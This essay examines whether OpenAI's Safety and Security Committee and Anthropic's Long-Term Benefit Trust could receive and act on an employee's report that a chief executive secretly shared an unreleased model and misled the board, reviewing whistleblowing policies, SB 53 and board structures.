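# Can AI company safety committees and trusts handle reports about their own executives?

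## The two bodies and what a report about a chief executive demands of them

OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable AI models, each have a body meant to hold the company to its safety promises. OpenAI's is the Safety and Security Committee (the Committee), a small group of directors who review the safety of new models. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), whose members own no part of the company and elect most of its board. Both companies created these bodies with dangerous technology in mind, and it is not obvious that either body could help an employee who suspects the chief executive of misconduct.

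Suppose an engineer at one of these companies is checking who has used an unreleased model. The logs show two accounts that belong to outside investors, both friends of the chief executive. In a saved message, the chief executive tells a colleague to open the accounts and leave the investors' names off the access list. A month earlier, the chief executive told the board that nobody outside the company could use the model. The engineer has copies of the logs and the message but does not know whom to give them to, because every manager at the company works directly or indirectly for the chief executive.

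The secret access is the less clear of the two possible wrongs, though it matters for safety. An Anthropic team examines each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers, and the company may then delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). The two investors had access before any such decision. But chief executives have a large say in those decisions. At OpenAI, an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a designated alternate then decides whether a model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the company's published rules on catastrophic risk, ordinarily have the final word on risk assessments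 and release plans (Sharma, 2026). So the accused could argue that letting a few trusted people try a model is part of the job.

Misleading the board is much harder to defend, because directors cannot supervise someone who gives them false information. The engineer's report is therefore at least as much about honesty as about the model, and the people a company chose to judge models may not be the right people to judge the report.

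### Who can dismiss a chief executive

Stockholders own a corporation but mostly do not run it. They elect a board of directors, which chooses, oversees and can dismiss the chief executive. The chief executive and the other senior managers are the company's officers, and they hire and direct everyone else. Anthropic gave much the same account in 2023, when it first described the Trust in public. It objected that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so the main legal pressures on a board all push it towards stockholders' financial interests.

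The ordinary answer to the engineer's question is therefore the board, or some of its members. But an officer can also be a director, as chief executives often are, which complicates that answer.

Boards divide their work among committees, small groups of directors that each follow one subject, such as the accounts or executives' pay. A committee has only the powers that the board or the company's founding documents give it, and some committees can only make recommendations. Sitting on a safety committee does not give directors the power to dismiss the chief executive, which stays with the full board unless a written rule provides otherwise.

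Both companies run their businesses as public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document companies file in the United States before selling shares to the public, lists what the company has to balance: stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This legal structure helps the engineer less than one might hope, because it widens what directors may take into account but does not make them answerable to the public. Anthropic made the same point when it explained why it wanted something more.

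Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. The trustees of a purpose trust manage property for a stated aim instead. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside lawyers who helped design the Trust, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its aim mirrors the company's own. The Trust holds a special class of Anthropic stock, which pays its holder nothing but is valuable because it carries the right to choose directors.

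### The Committee and OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI's board formed the Committee on 28 May 2024. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman. Altman was also the chief executive, so he would have had a conflict of interest in judging a report about himself. Five senior employees joined them, including the chief scientist and the heads of alignment research and security. The Committee's first task was to spend 90 days evaluating the company's safety processes and safeguards. It could only make recommendations to the full board, which would review them before OpenAI told the public which ones it had adopted. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined the Committee that June.

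The 90-day review led OpenAI to restructure the Committee. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (16 September 2024), it would become an independent oversight committee of the board. Zico Kolter, director of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. Altman and the five employees were no longer on it. Company leaders would brief the Committee on the safety evaluations of major new models, and the Committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had addressed its concerns. The Committee would also approve the framework of risk assessments and success criteria for model launches.

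This remit covers models and the processes for building and releasing them. OpenAI wrote that the Committee would oversee those processes "among other things", which leaves some room for a wider reading. But OpenAI did not mention complaints against its own officers in either announcement, so it seems the company did not have such complaints in mind.

A year later, the attorneys general of California and Delaware also took an interest in the Committee's powers. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit research laboratory, and by 2025 it wanted a more conventional business structure so that it could raise capital more easily. The two attorneys general allowed the change on certain conditions, set out in agreements reached that October. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reported that the central condition was a promise to put decisions about safety and security before financial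 considerations. The two states also made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements. He is the only person named in the California memorandum apart from Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general.

According to Stokel-Walker, that memorandum also lets the Committee require changes to safety procedures, up to halting the release of a model that would otherwise meet the company's own safety thresholds. Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirm authority the Committee already had. If he is right, the main change is that OpenAI has now given undertakings to state officials, who can hold it to them. The company had announced the Committee's 2024 powers on its own initiative and could presumably have withdrawn them the same way.

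The restructuring also left OpenAI with two tiers, each with its own board.

| Tier | What it is | Its place in the chain above the chief executive | Where the Committee comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | The nonprofit, which holds 26% of the equity in the business | Appoints and removes every director of OpenAI Group | The Committee sits here, and Kolter is a director of this tier only |
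| OpenAI Group | The public benefit corporation that runs the business | Its board oversees the chief executive | Kolter may attend board meetings as an observer |

The Foundation controls Group through its right to appoint and remove Group's directors, which, as Stokel-Walker notes, the California memorandum confirms. Its 26% stake alone would not be enough to control an ordinary company. The Committee therefore stands above the chief executive on an organisation chart, but it is several steps from any decision to dismiss one. If Kolter and the other members believed the engineer, their formal route would be to persuade the rest of the Foundation's board, which could press Group's directors or replace them. Members who also sit on Group's board could raise the matter there directly, but only as individual directors with one vote each.

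### The Trust and Anthropic's listing

Anthropic planned a body like the Trust almost from its start. Its 2021 investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that was due to elect its first director in 2023, and Anthropic used the intervening time to rework the legal structure and look for suitable members. In 2023 it amended its charter to create the Class T shares, which only the Trust holds and which let it elect and remove certain directors. The first five trustees came from backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

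Morley and colleagues describe a schedule under which the Trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then a majority of three, as time passed or as the company reached fundraising milestones. Anthropic promised the Trust a majority within four years in any event. The company wanted a chance to correct an experimental design, and it thought a young company works best with few parties to consult. A 2024 press account, reproduced in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, put the second seat in July of that year and the third in November.

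The board later grew to seven seats. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) counted four of them, a majority, as the Trust's in early October 2026. But Jay Kreps had resigned as a director in May and the Trust had not yet filled the vacancy, so the directors it had chosen made up only three of the six then sitting. In the engineer's case, the difference between a majority and half of the directors could decide a vote.

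Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. They opened 34% above the offer price, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The Trust kept its right to four of the seven board seats. The co-founders received a single founder share with 50.1% of the general stockholder vote, which covers the election of the other three directors.

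In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it expected the Trust to deal with extreme events and long-range questions, such as whether the company's leaders have reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first to market. It did not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. By July 2026, when Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, became a trustee, Anthropic (2026) was describing the Trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. Either description could cover a chief executive who secretly hands out an unreleased model, although neither was written with individual misconduct in mind.

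Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the filing that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That will disappoint anyone who wants experts to scrutinise the models, but it may be mildly good news for the engineer, because deciding whether a chief executive misled the board takes experience of institutions more than skill in machine learning.

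Anthropic's board also has a Safety and Risk Committee, which has a similar name to OpenAI's Committee and is separate from the Trust. In Sharma's summary, it helps to oversee the safety and security of models. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story from the day after the filing, lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic announced that the Trust appointed Narasimhan to the board, and loops infers by elimination that it appointed Liddell too. Unlike the trustees, these two have votes on the board, which can dismiss the chief executive. It is less certain that they would treat the engineer's evidence as committee business. An unreleased model in the hands of outsiders is plausibly a security matter, but a false statement to the board is harder to classify as one.

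### What a recipient needs

For the engineer's report to have any effect, whoever receives it needs five things: a way to receive it, independence from the accused, information, power over the accused, and protection from being overruled. This list comes from tracing the steps between the engineer's evidence and a decision about the chief executive, and asking where the process could stop. No statute sets it out. A body can have some of these things and completely lack others.

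For a report about the chief executive to reach either body, the engineer needs an address that they know about and trust, and the person who receives the report must not work for the chief executive. A web page that only names the directors and trustees does not provide such an address. If all the known routes run through managers or the company's lawyers, the chief executive may hear about the report before any overseer does, and may have time to close the accounts and prepare an explanation.

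The people who read the report must also be independent of the person it accuses. The Trust's design addresses the financial threat to independence, since trustees who own no shares lose nothing if a scandal lowers the share price. But they may still feel loyal to a chief executive they admire, or have learnt most of what they know about the company from its management. If the accused sits on the receiving body, that body also needs a recusal rule, which obliges members to step aside from decisions in which they have a personal interest.

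The recipient needs an information right, meaning an entitlement to see documents and question staff that management cannot refuse. A few log entries and one message prove little. The chief executive might reply that the accounts belonged to an approved test, or that a director knew about them all along. To check such claims, the recipient would need the complete logs, the board's papers from the month before and a conversation with the colleague who opened the accounts. OpenAI arranged for company leaders to brief the Committee on safety evaluations. Such briefings may work well enough when the question is how a model performed, but they are a poor substitute for that evidence here because the leader's own account is in dispute.

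If the evidence holds up, the recipient needs to be able to cut off the chief executive's access to the company's systems during an inquiry, suspend them, or dismiss them. The power that the California memorandum most plainly gives the Committee is to halt a release, which does not clearly help here because the chief executive shared the model without releasing it. To act against the chief executive, the Committee would have to go through the two OpenAI boards, and the Trust through the directors it elects. How much this matters depends on how quickly those boards and directors would act, and on whether they would believe a report they had not received themselves.

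Finally, the decision has to last. That depends partly on who can legally change the recipient's powers, replace its members or abolish it, and partly on who else can make the decision impossible to carry out. OpenAI's board had the authority to dismiss Altman and did so in November 2023, but he was back four days later after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors.

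## How an employee's report reaches these bodies, or stops before them

Neither company has published a way for an employee to report directly to the Trust or the Committee. Anthropic's published reporting policy contains no route to the Trust. Under OpenAI's policy, compliance staff may send a concern about AI safety to one of several places, including the Committee. The engineer's report would therefore probably start with people who work for the chief executive, and whether it went further would depend largely on them.

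In June 2024, a group of current and former AI company employees, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter under the name "Right to Warn". According to Whistleblower Network News' *Open letter from OpenAI employees highlights concerns around oversight and whistleblower protections*, the signatories wanted anonymous channels through which current and former employees could take concerns to a company's board, regulators or other suitable bodies. They also asked companies to accept open criticism and to stop punishing people who went public.

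Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quoted OpenAI's reply, in which the company said it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and said it would keep talking to governments and civil society. It had also opened an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, that April. The signatories had asked for an anonymous channel that also reached the board, and OpenAI did not address board access in the reply Platformer quoted.

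### Anthropic's channel for breaches of its safety policy

Anthropic built its channel around its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its published rules on catastrophic risk. An earlier version of the policy committed the company to a process for staff to report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. That process sends reports to one executive, which is less than the Right to Warn signatories wanted.

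In 2024 an Anthropic employee described in an online discussion how they would use the company's reporting channel. They would find a two-page policy on the internal network and follow a link to a reporting platform that an outside firm runs. The link also worked on personal devices and for former employees. After submitting a report, they would get a random password for logging in later to exchange messages. The report went by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. Anyone who did not trust McCandlish with it could escalate to the board of directors, but the person responsible for those escalations was Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

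Others in the discussion objected that an employee reporting a concern about the chief executive would want to contact a director from outside that family. The Anthropic employee thought Daniela Amodei would handle such a report properly, but accepted that contacting her about Dario might be uncomfortable. They guessed that they would email another board member instead, and offered to suggest adding that option to the policy. This is one person's informal account and cannot establish how the company would have treated a real complaint, but it is telling that a well-disposed insider expected to bypass the official channel to report the chief executive.

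Anthropic published a version of the policy in December 2025. A month earlier, it had said that its policy was not public and that it expected to share more soon. It was responding to a survey of AI companies, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), an early review by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises AI company insiders, describes an arrangement that had changed little since 2024. Employees could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service, and reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, by then Jared Kaplan, another co-founder. Reports about that officer's conduct went instead to the president, Daniela Amodei, as before.

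Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026. It kept the intake team, the anonymous hotline and the Responsible Scaling Officer as the default recipient, but replaced the alternative recipient with a list of senior leaders, which it redacted from the public version. Employees can presumably see the full list, which is what would matter to the engineer, but outsiders cannot tell whether it includes anyone who does not work for the chief executive.

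Under the policy, the board receives an update on reports each quarter. It receives prompt notice only when the company has substantiated a report and the report involves a material safety risk. The people who handle the engineer's report would therefore have to reach a conclusion about their own chief executive before the board received prompt notice. Even if they found every allegation true, the report might not involve a material safety risk. A false statement to the board is hard to describe as one, and the secret accounts might not qualify either if the two investors did nothing dangerous with the model. In that case, the board could wait up to three months to learn of a proven deception.

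The channel's narrow scope may be a bigger obstacle than who receives the reports. The channel exists for breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is organised around recommendations for the industry, a safety roadmap, regular reports on the risks of the company's models, and governance. A chief executive who knowingly put false statements into one of those risk reports would presumably breach the policy. It is much less clear that opening two accounts for friends would. AIWI points out that Anthropic handles other kinds of misconduct under separate policies, which it had not made public. The broader compliance policy, the one most likely to cover the engineer's case, is still unpublished.

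The company's other channels do not obviously fill the gap. Anthropic's transparency page, updated in July 2026, lists three ways for employees to raise safety concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting improvements, and the anonymous channel for breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The forum is not meant for accusations against the chief executive, and the engineer would probably not want to post one there.

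In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic chose the strongest available description of its whistleblowing function, which says the function can open investigations into senior management by itself and hire outside experts without approval. AIWI also credits Anthropic as the first frontier AI company to commit publicly to monitoring its reporting system, with internal and external reviews. But Anthropic's answer was multiple choice, so it's not clear from it who would decide what to do if an investigation confirmed an accusation against the chief executive. The Trust has other sources of information, such as the risk reports that Anthropic shares with it, but nothing in the published reporting policy would bring the engineer's logs to a trustee.

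### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI published a three-page Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 (OpenAI, 2024) and replaced it with a thirteen-page version on 12 January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Only the newer version mentions the Committee. It also divides reports into two kinds, which different people handle in different ways.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Breaches of law or company policy, including intentional breaches of AI policies | Good-faith concerns that OpenAI's models or products could cause harm |
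| Who handles it | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security | Compliance, with experts on the subject |
| What they do | Gather documents, interview people and decide whether someone broke a rule | Check whether the right people are deciding on the basis of enough information |
| Formal investigation? | Yes | No |
| Who else may hear of it | The Audit Committee, depending on how serious it is | Senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body) or the Committee |

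The engineer's evidence fits the misconduct track well. OpenAI's examples of misconduct include improper access to systems, bypassing access controls, using company property for personal purposes and undisclosed relationships. Lying to the board is not on the list, but the company also invites reports of misconduct that the list leaves out. However, the policy mentions the Committee only in the track for AI safety concerns. If the engineer reports misconduct, investigators will collect evidence and may tell the Audit Committee, which is a different group of directors. If the engineer reports an AI safety concern, perhaps because the secret access broke the company's framework for assessing dangerous models, Compliance may pass it to the Committee, but nobody has to investigate whether the chief executive did anything wrong. Trying to make both reports may be the best way for the engineer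 to use this policy.

The Compliance team manages the Integrity Line, which accepts both kinds of report. OpenAI states that it has no access to metadata that could identify an anonymous caller. In the 2024 version, OpenAI also forbade staff to try to find out who had made an anonymous report, but the 2026 text does not include that ban. Technical anonymity may not help the engineer much, because if only a few people had reason to look at the access logs, the chief executive could guess who made the report. The Anthropic employee who described that company's channel in 2024 admitted that little could be done about this problem beyond promising not to retaliate.

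OpenAI does not explain in the policy what happens when a report names the chief executive. The closest provision is a check for conflicts of interest before the company assigns a report to a team. This could keep the report away from someone who is personally involved, but everyone on the investigating teams still works for a company that the accused runs. After reaching a finding, the investigator reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. A chief executive has no manager except the board, and the policy does not state that the board takes over this role.

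The newer version is vaguer on this point than the old one. In 2024 OpenAI wrote that it had a process for escalating certain categories of concern directly to the Audit Committee, but it did not publish the categories. In 2026 it wrote, in both the policy and the accompanying announcement (OpenAI, 2026), that it "may" notify the Audit Committee. The company may have kept its old process and described it more loosely, but an employee who reads the current text cannot count on any board committee learning of a report.

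In survey answers from November 2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that employees could submit reports to a board member or a board committee, and that its whistleblowing function could investigate senior management without approval. Its published list of contacts includes managers, HR, Legal, Compliance and the Integrity Line, but no director. However, OpenAI offers that list only as a set of examples and invites employees to report misconduct in whatever way they find most comfortable. An engineer who wrote to a director could therefore argue that they had followed the policy, though they would have to find the director's address themselves.

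AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new version the most comprehensive policy published by any frontier AI company. AIWI had reviewed the 2024 version and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. It found that the new policy significantly or partly addressed eight, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI replied that it had begun the revision before receiving the review. One of AIWI's main complaints was that the legal team controlled the process. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* made the same criticism, because the lawyers who received a complaint would also have to defend the company against it. Compliance now coordinates the process, which AIWI counts as progress, although it could not tell how independent Compliance is of the executives.

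The remaining gaps are the ones that matter most for a report about a chief executive. AIWI found no separate process for accusations against senior leaders, no right of appeal, and no way for a dissatisfied employee to take a concern directly to the Committee. OpenAI may offer some of these in practice, as AIWI acknowledged, but an employee deciding whether to report has only the written policy to go on.

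### What California law adds

Since January 2026 both companies have had to consider California law as well as their own policies. The main duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, apply to large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. In late January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified OpenAI as the only company publicly known to meet both tests. By July, Anthropic was saying that it used one of its safety frameworks to comply with the act, so it seems to accept that the act covers it too.

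*California § 1107.1* (Counsel Stack, 2025) requires a large developer to provide a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the duty to share does not apply to that person.

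This is the closest thing to a legal guarantee that an accusation against a chief executive will reach the board. In one respect it is stronger than either company's published policy, because it applies whether or not anybody has substantiated the report. The act's exception for the accused removes the company's duty to tell the chief executive, but it does not expressly forbid anyone to do so. The other officers, who all work for the chief executive, remain on the list of recipients. AIWI treats a separate escalation process for misconduct by senior leaders as a requirement of the act, but the text goes no further than this exception.

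The act also limits who can use the process and what they can report. It gives access to "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a broad reading could cover anyone responsible for information security, probably including an engineer who checks access logs, while a narrow reading might cover only part of the safety team. It also argues that, under older California law, any employee who reports a violation of law through the internal channel should be protected from retaliation. It is less certain whether companies must let every employee use the channel.

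The report must concern either a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act's transparency rules. A risk is catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Two investors trying out a model would not normally come close to that threshold.

A transparency violation is more promising. Developers must publish a report on a new frontier model before or when they deploy it, and the California Legislature defined deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use. If the two investors were only using the model, the chief executive may have deployed it without the required report. The act makes an exception for outsiders whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so the chief executive could claim that the investors were testing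 it.

The false statement to the board is harder to bring under the act. The act prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, or about whether it follows its own safety framework. A chief executive who misleads the board is deceiving the developer, so it would be a stretch to treat that as a statement by the developer. The engineer would do better to base a report under SB 53 on the secret access and include the false statement as supporting evidence.

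The Institute for Law & AI also notes that the act does not define a "reasonable" internal process. A company might meet the requirement with a channel run by its lawyers, or by an executive who could be the subject of a report, and either could discourage people from using it. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is negligible for companies of this size, although an employee who sued could also win damages and a court order.

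### Whether trustees and Kolter count as officers or directors

If trustees or the Committee's chair counted as "officers and directors", they would receive the engineer's report every quarter under SB 53. The act does not define either word, so the natural starting point is the ordinary corporate meaning.

Anthropic's trustees almost certainly do not count as directors under the act. They do not sit on the board or manage the company, and their power over board seats makes them more like stockholders with special voting rights. Because they choose most of the board, they arguably need to know about accusations against the chief executive. That is a good reason for Anthropic to tell them voluntarily, but it does not make them directors. The act should bring the report to the directors whom the Trust elects, but it does not require them to pass it on to the trustees. It also brings the report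 to Daniela Amodei, who is president and chairs the board, unless the report accuses her too.

Kolter's case is less clear, because he is a director of the OpenAI Foundation but only an observer at OpenAI Group. The developer must share reports with its officers and directors, and the developer is presumably OpenAI Group or whichever of its subsidiaries trains the models. The Foundation would count as an affiliate, since the California Legislature defined that term to include any person who controls another. But the act mentions affiliates only when calculating a company's revenue, not in the duty to share reports, which suggests that the legislature deliberately left parent organisations out of that duty.

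OpenAI could argue for a more generous reading of the act. Its own policy describes the Committee as part of "the Company's Board of Directors" and defines the company as OpenAI and its subsidiaries, without distinguishing between the two boards. If OpenAI treats the boards as one for this purpose, it may already send Kolter the quarterly reports. On the more natural reading, though, he has no right to them. Any Committee members who also sit on Group's board would receive the reports as directors of Group, but Kolter, who chairs the Committee, might have to hear about them from those members or by observing a meeting.

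### Complaints to the audit committee

A second legal route leads to the board's audit committee. The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. At companies whose shares trade on a US exchange, the act requires the audit committee to set up procedures for receiving, keeping and handling complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing. The committee must also give employees a confidential and anonymous way to raise concerns about questionable accounting or auditing. It can hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company has to pay for them.

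Anthropic came under these rules with its Nasdaq debut, which Euronews reported. In its filing before the listing, Anthropic described itself as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. That status exempts a company from several requirements about independent directors, but it does not remove the audit committee's duties. OpenAI would come under the same rules if it listed its shares.

This route would work better than the Trust or the Committee for a report that a chief executive falsified revenue, because the law makes a group of directors responsible for the complaint. It suits the engineer's case less well, because secret access to a model is not on its face an accounting matter. The engineer might argue that the chief executive gave two investors something valuable without recording it, or that investors who bought shares relied on false statements about the company's controls. Either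 argument would need evidence beyond a few log entries. The law requires procedures for handling complaints but does not require directors to read each one themselves, so complaints may still go first to the company's compliance staff or lawyers.

An audit committee might still look at the case. Its members are directors, so the false statement deceived them personally, and they have a budget for outside lawyers. This may be why OpenAI links serious misconduct to its Audit Committee rather than to the committee that oversees safety. The more the engineer's evidence concerns honesty, the less likely either company's formal process is to send it to the body the public associates with safety.

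### Writing to a trustee or to Kolter directly

The engineer could send the logs straight to a trustee or to Kolter, but might not be legally protected for doing so. The section of SB 53 that Counsel Stack reproduces protects covered employees who disclose information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. A trustee is not an employee and has authority over board seats, not over engineers. Kolter chairs a committee that can halt a model's release, so one could argue that he has some authority over the people who build it, but an employee would take a considerable risk by relying on that argument.

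Confidentiality agreements add to the risk. OpenAI prohibits current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, and access records for an unreleased model could well be confidential. A company might not enforce such an agreement against someone who wrote to one of its own overseers. Employees would have more reason to believe this if Anthropic and OpenAI said so in their policies.

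Reporting only inside the company is not necessarily safer than going outside it. AIWI warns that one federal whistleblower law, the Dodd-Frank Act, does not protect people from retaliation if they never report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In its earlier review, AIWI also cited a figure that 95% of the retaliation cases the Commission has documented involved people who had first reported internally. But most whistleblowers report internally first, as they did in 75% of the Commission's successful cases in 2021. Most victims of retaliation would therefore have done so too, and the 95% figure overstates how much internal reporting adds to the danger.

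The attorney general of California is the only recipient outside both companies that SB 53 specifically names, and OpenAI's policy points employees to that office's hotline. The same office negotiated the memorandum that sets out the Committee's powers, so it already has an interest in whether OpenAI's leaders deceive their overseers. But the Institute for Law & AI cautions that SB 53 does not guarantee anonymity or confidentiality to people who report externally, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act unless someone has broken the law.

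## Who sits on these bodies and how independent they are

Even if the engineer's logs reach Kolter or one of the trustees, whoever reads them has to be willing to conclude that the chief executive lied. That willingness depends on who chose them, who can remove them, what they stand to gain or lose, and what personal ties they have to the accused. An overseer can be independent in one of these ways but not in another. For example, someone who owns no shares may still be an old friend of the chief executive, and even a stranger has a good reason to accept an innocent explanation if the chief executive can dismiss them.

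### Altman's seat on the Committee in 2024

OpenAI's original Committee would have struggled with a report about Altman, because he was one of the four directors leading it. When OpenAI announced the Committee, Fortune (2024) suggested that his role could attract scrutiny. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike had led research together on controlling future AI systems, and both had left OpenAI earlier that month. Leike complained on leaving that the company had neglected "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products", and said he had long disagreed with its leaders about priorities. Less than two weeks later, Altman, the most senior of those leaders, was helping to lead the Committee that would review the company's safety.

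A recusal rule would have solved only part of the problem. If Altman had left the room while the Committee discussed a complaint about him, five of the eight remaining members would have been employees who worked under him. Only Taylor, D'Angelo and Seligman could have discussed it without worrying about their jobs at the company.

Altman, the five employees and Taylor, who chaired OpenAI's board, left the Committee in September 2024. OpenAI presented the change as a result of the 90-day review and did not mention Altman or the criticism of his role. The change removed the most obvious conflict, since nobody on the new Committee worked for the chief executive. But Altman remained a director. When Kolter, the Committee's future chair, joined him on the board that August, OpenAI announced that Kolter would also sit on the Committee with Altman, so the two were fellow members for a few weeks.

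### The Committee's present members

In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on training AI from human feedback, to the Committee. If nobody has left since 2024, it now has five members.

| Member | Background | Place on OpenAI Group's board |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | Professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University | Observer |
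| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher who has also worked at the US government's AI standards centre | Observer |
| Adam D'Angelo | Co-founder and chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website | Director as of October 2025 |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general | Director as of October 2025 |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Director as of October 2025 |

These members are better suited to handling the engineer's report than the Committee's remit suggests. Seligman was the top lawyer at a large company, where investigating misconduct is an ordinary part of the job. D'Angelo was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, so he has been willing to act against the chief executive. He was also the only one of them who kept a board seat after Altman returned. But he has a different conflict of interest. His company, Quora, runs Poe, an app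 that sells access to chatbots from OpenAI and its rivals, which makes Quora a customer of OpenAI and to some extent a competitor.

Christiano used to lead research on aligning language models at OpenAI, and he was one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Trust before he left for a government job in 2024. When he joined the Committee, he published *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), in which he estimated a 4% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year, and 15% within three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He said his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify.

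Christiano published this when he took the job, so he does not seem afraid of annoying management. But he was writing about the danger of losing control of AI systems, and he also said he was encouraged by how seriously the board and the company's leaders took these issues. An overseer can be sceptical of a company's safety measures and still trust its chief executive personally, and the engineer would need them to question that trust.

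### How far Altman is from the people who would judge him

The Foundation's board supervises Group's board, but nearly the same people sit on both. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on Group's board, including Altman. Under its agreements with the attorneys general, OpenAI had to keep the Committee's chair off Group's board. Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including that chair, had to be people who were not Group directors. Christiano was appointed a few weeks before that deadline, and his appointment appears to meet the condition because he is only an observer on Group's board.

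The overlap lets some Committee members take the report straight to Group's board, but it makes the Foundation much less useful as a second opinion. If Group's directors accepted the chief executive's explanation, anyone who appealed to the Foundation would be asking mostly the same people to admit a mistake. Kolter and Christiano would be the exceptions, but they could not outvote the rest.

Altman also seems to have some say in who joins the Committee. A nonprofit has no stockholders to elect its directors, so the Foundation's board fills its own seats and presumably decides who sits on its committees. Altman was already on the board when Nakasone and Kolter joined, and probably when Christiano did. It isn't public whether he voted on any of their appointments.

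A chief executive with one vote does not control the board's choice of candidates, but probably has more influence than that vote alone gives, because the other directors want people who can work with the company's leaders. The board could presumably also remove a member from the Committee. Removing Kolter would be awkward because he is named in the California memorandum, but the other members do not have that protection.

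Less is publicly known about the members' financial interests. Before the restructuring, OpenAI stated that its independent directors held no equity in the company. It is unclear whether this is still true of the independent directors on Group's board, and companies commonly pay outside directors partly in shares. A member who held shares could lose money if a scandal forced out the chief executive, but could also lose money by leaving a dishonest one in charge.

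### How trustees get and keep their seats

The Trust has five seats, four of which were filled when Anthropic went public. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington. Bernanke joined in July 2026. Christopher Stubbs joined that October, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Shah is the only remaining trustee from the original 2023 group. Because two of the four had served for less than five months, the trustees had little shared experience of dealing with the company's leaders.

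Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year of searching and interviewing. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors. They do this by majority vote and give the board's Nominating and Governance Committee advance notice, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), which draws on the company's final prospectus. Anthropic also says the trustees choose new members "in consultation with the company". Neither account mentions a veto. Dario Amodei has no vote on who becomes a trustee, which is an advantage over the arrangement at OpenAI.

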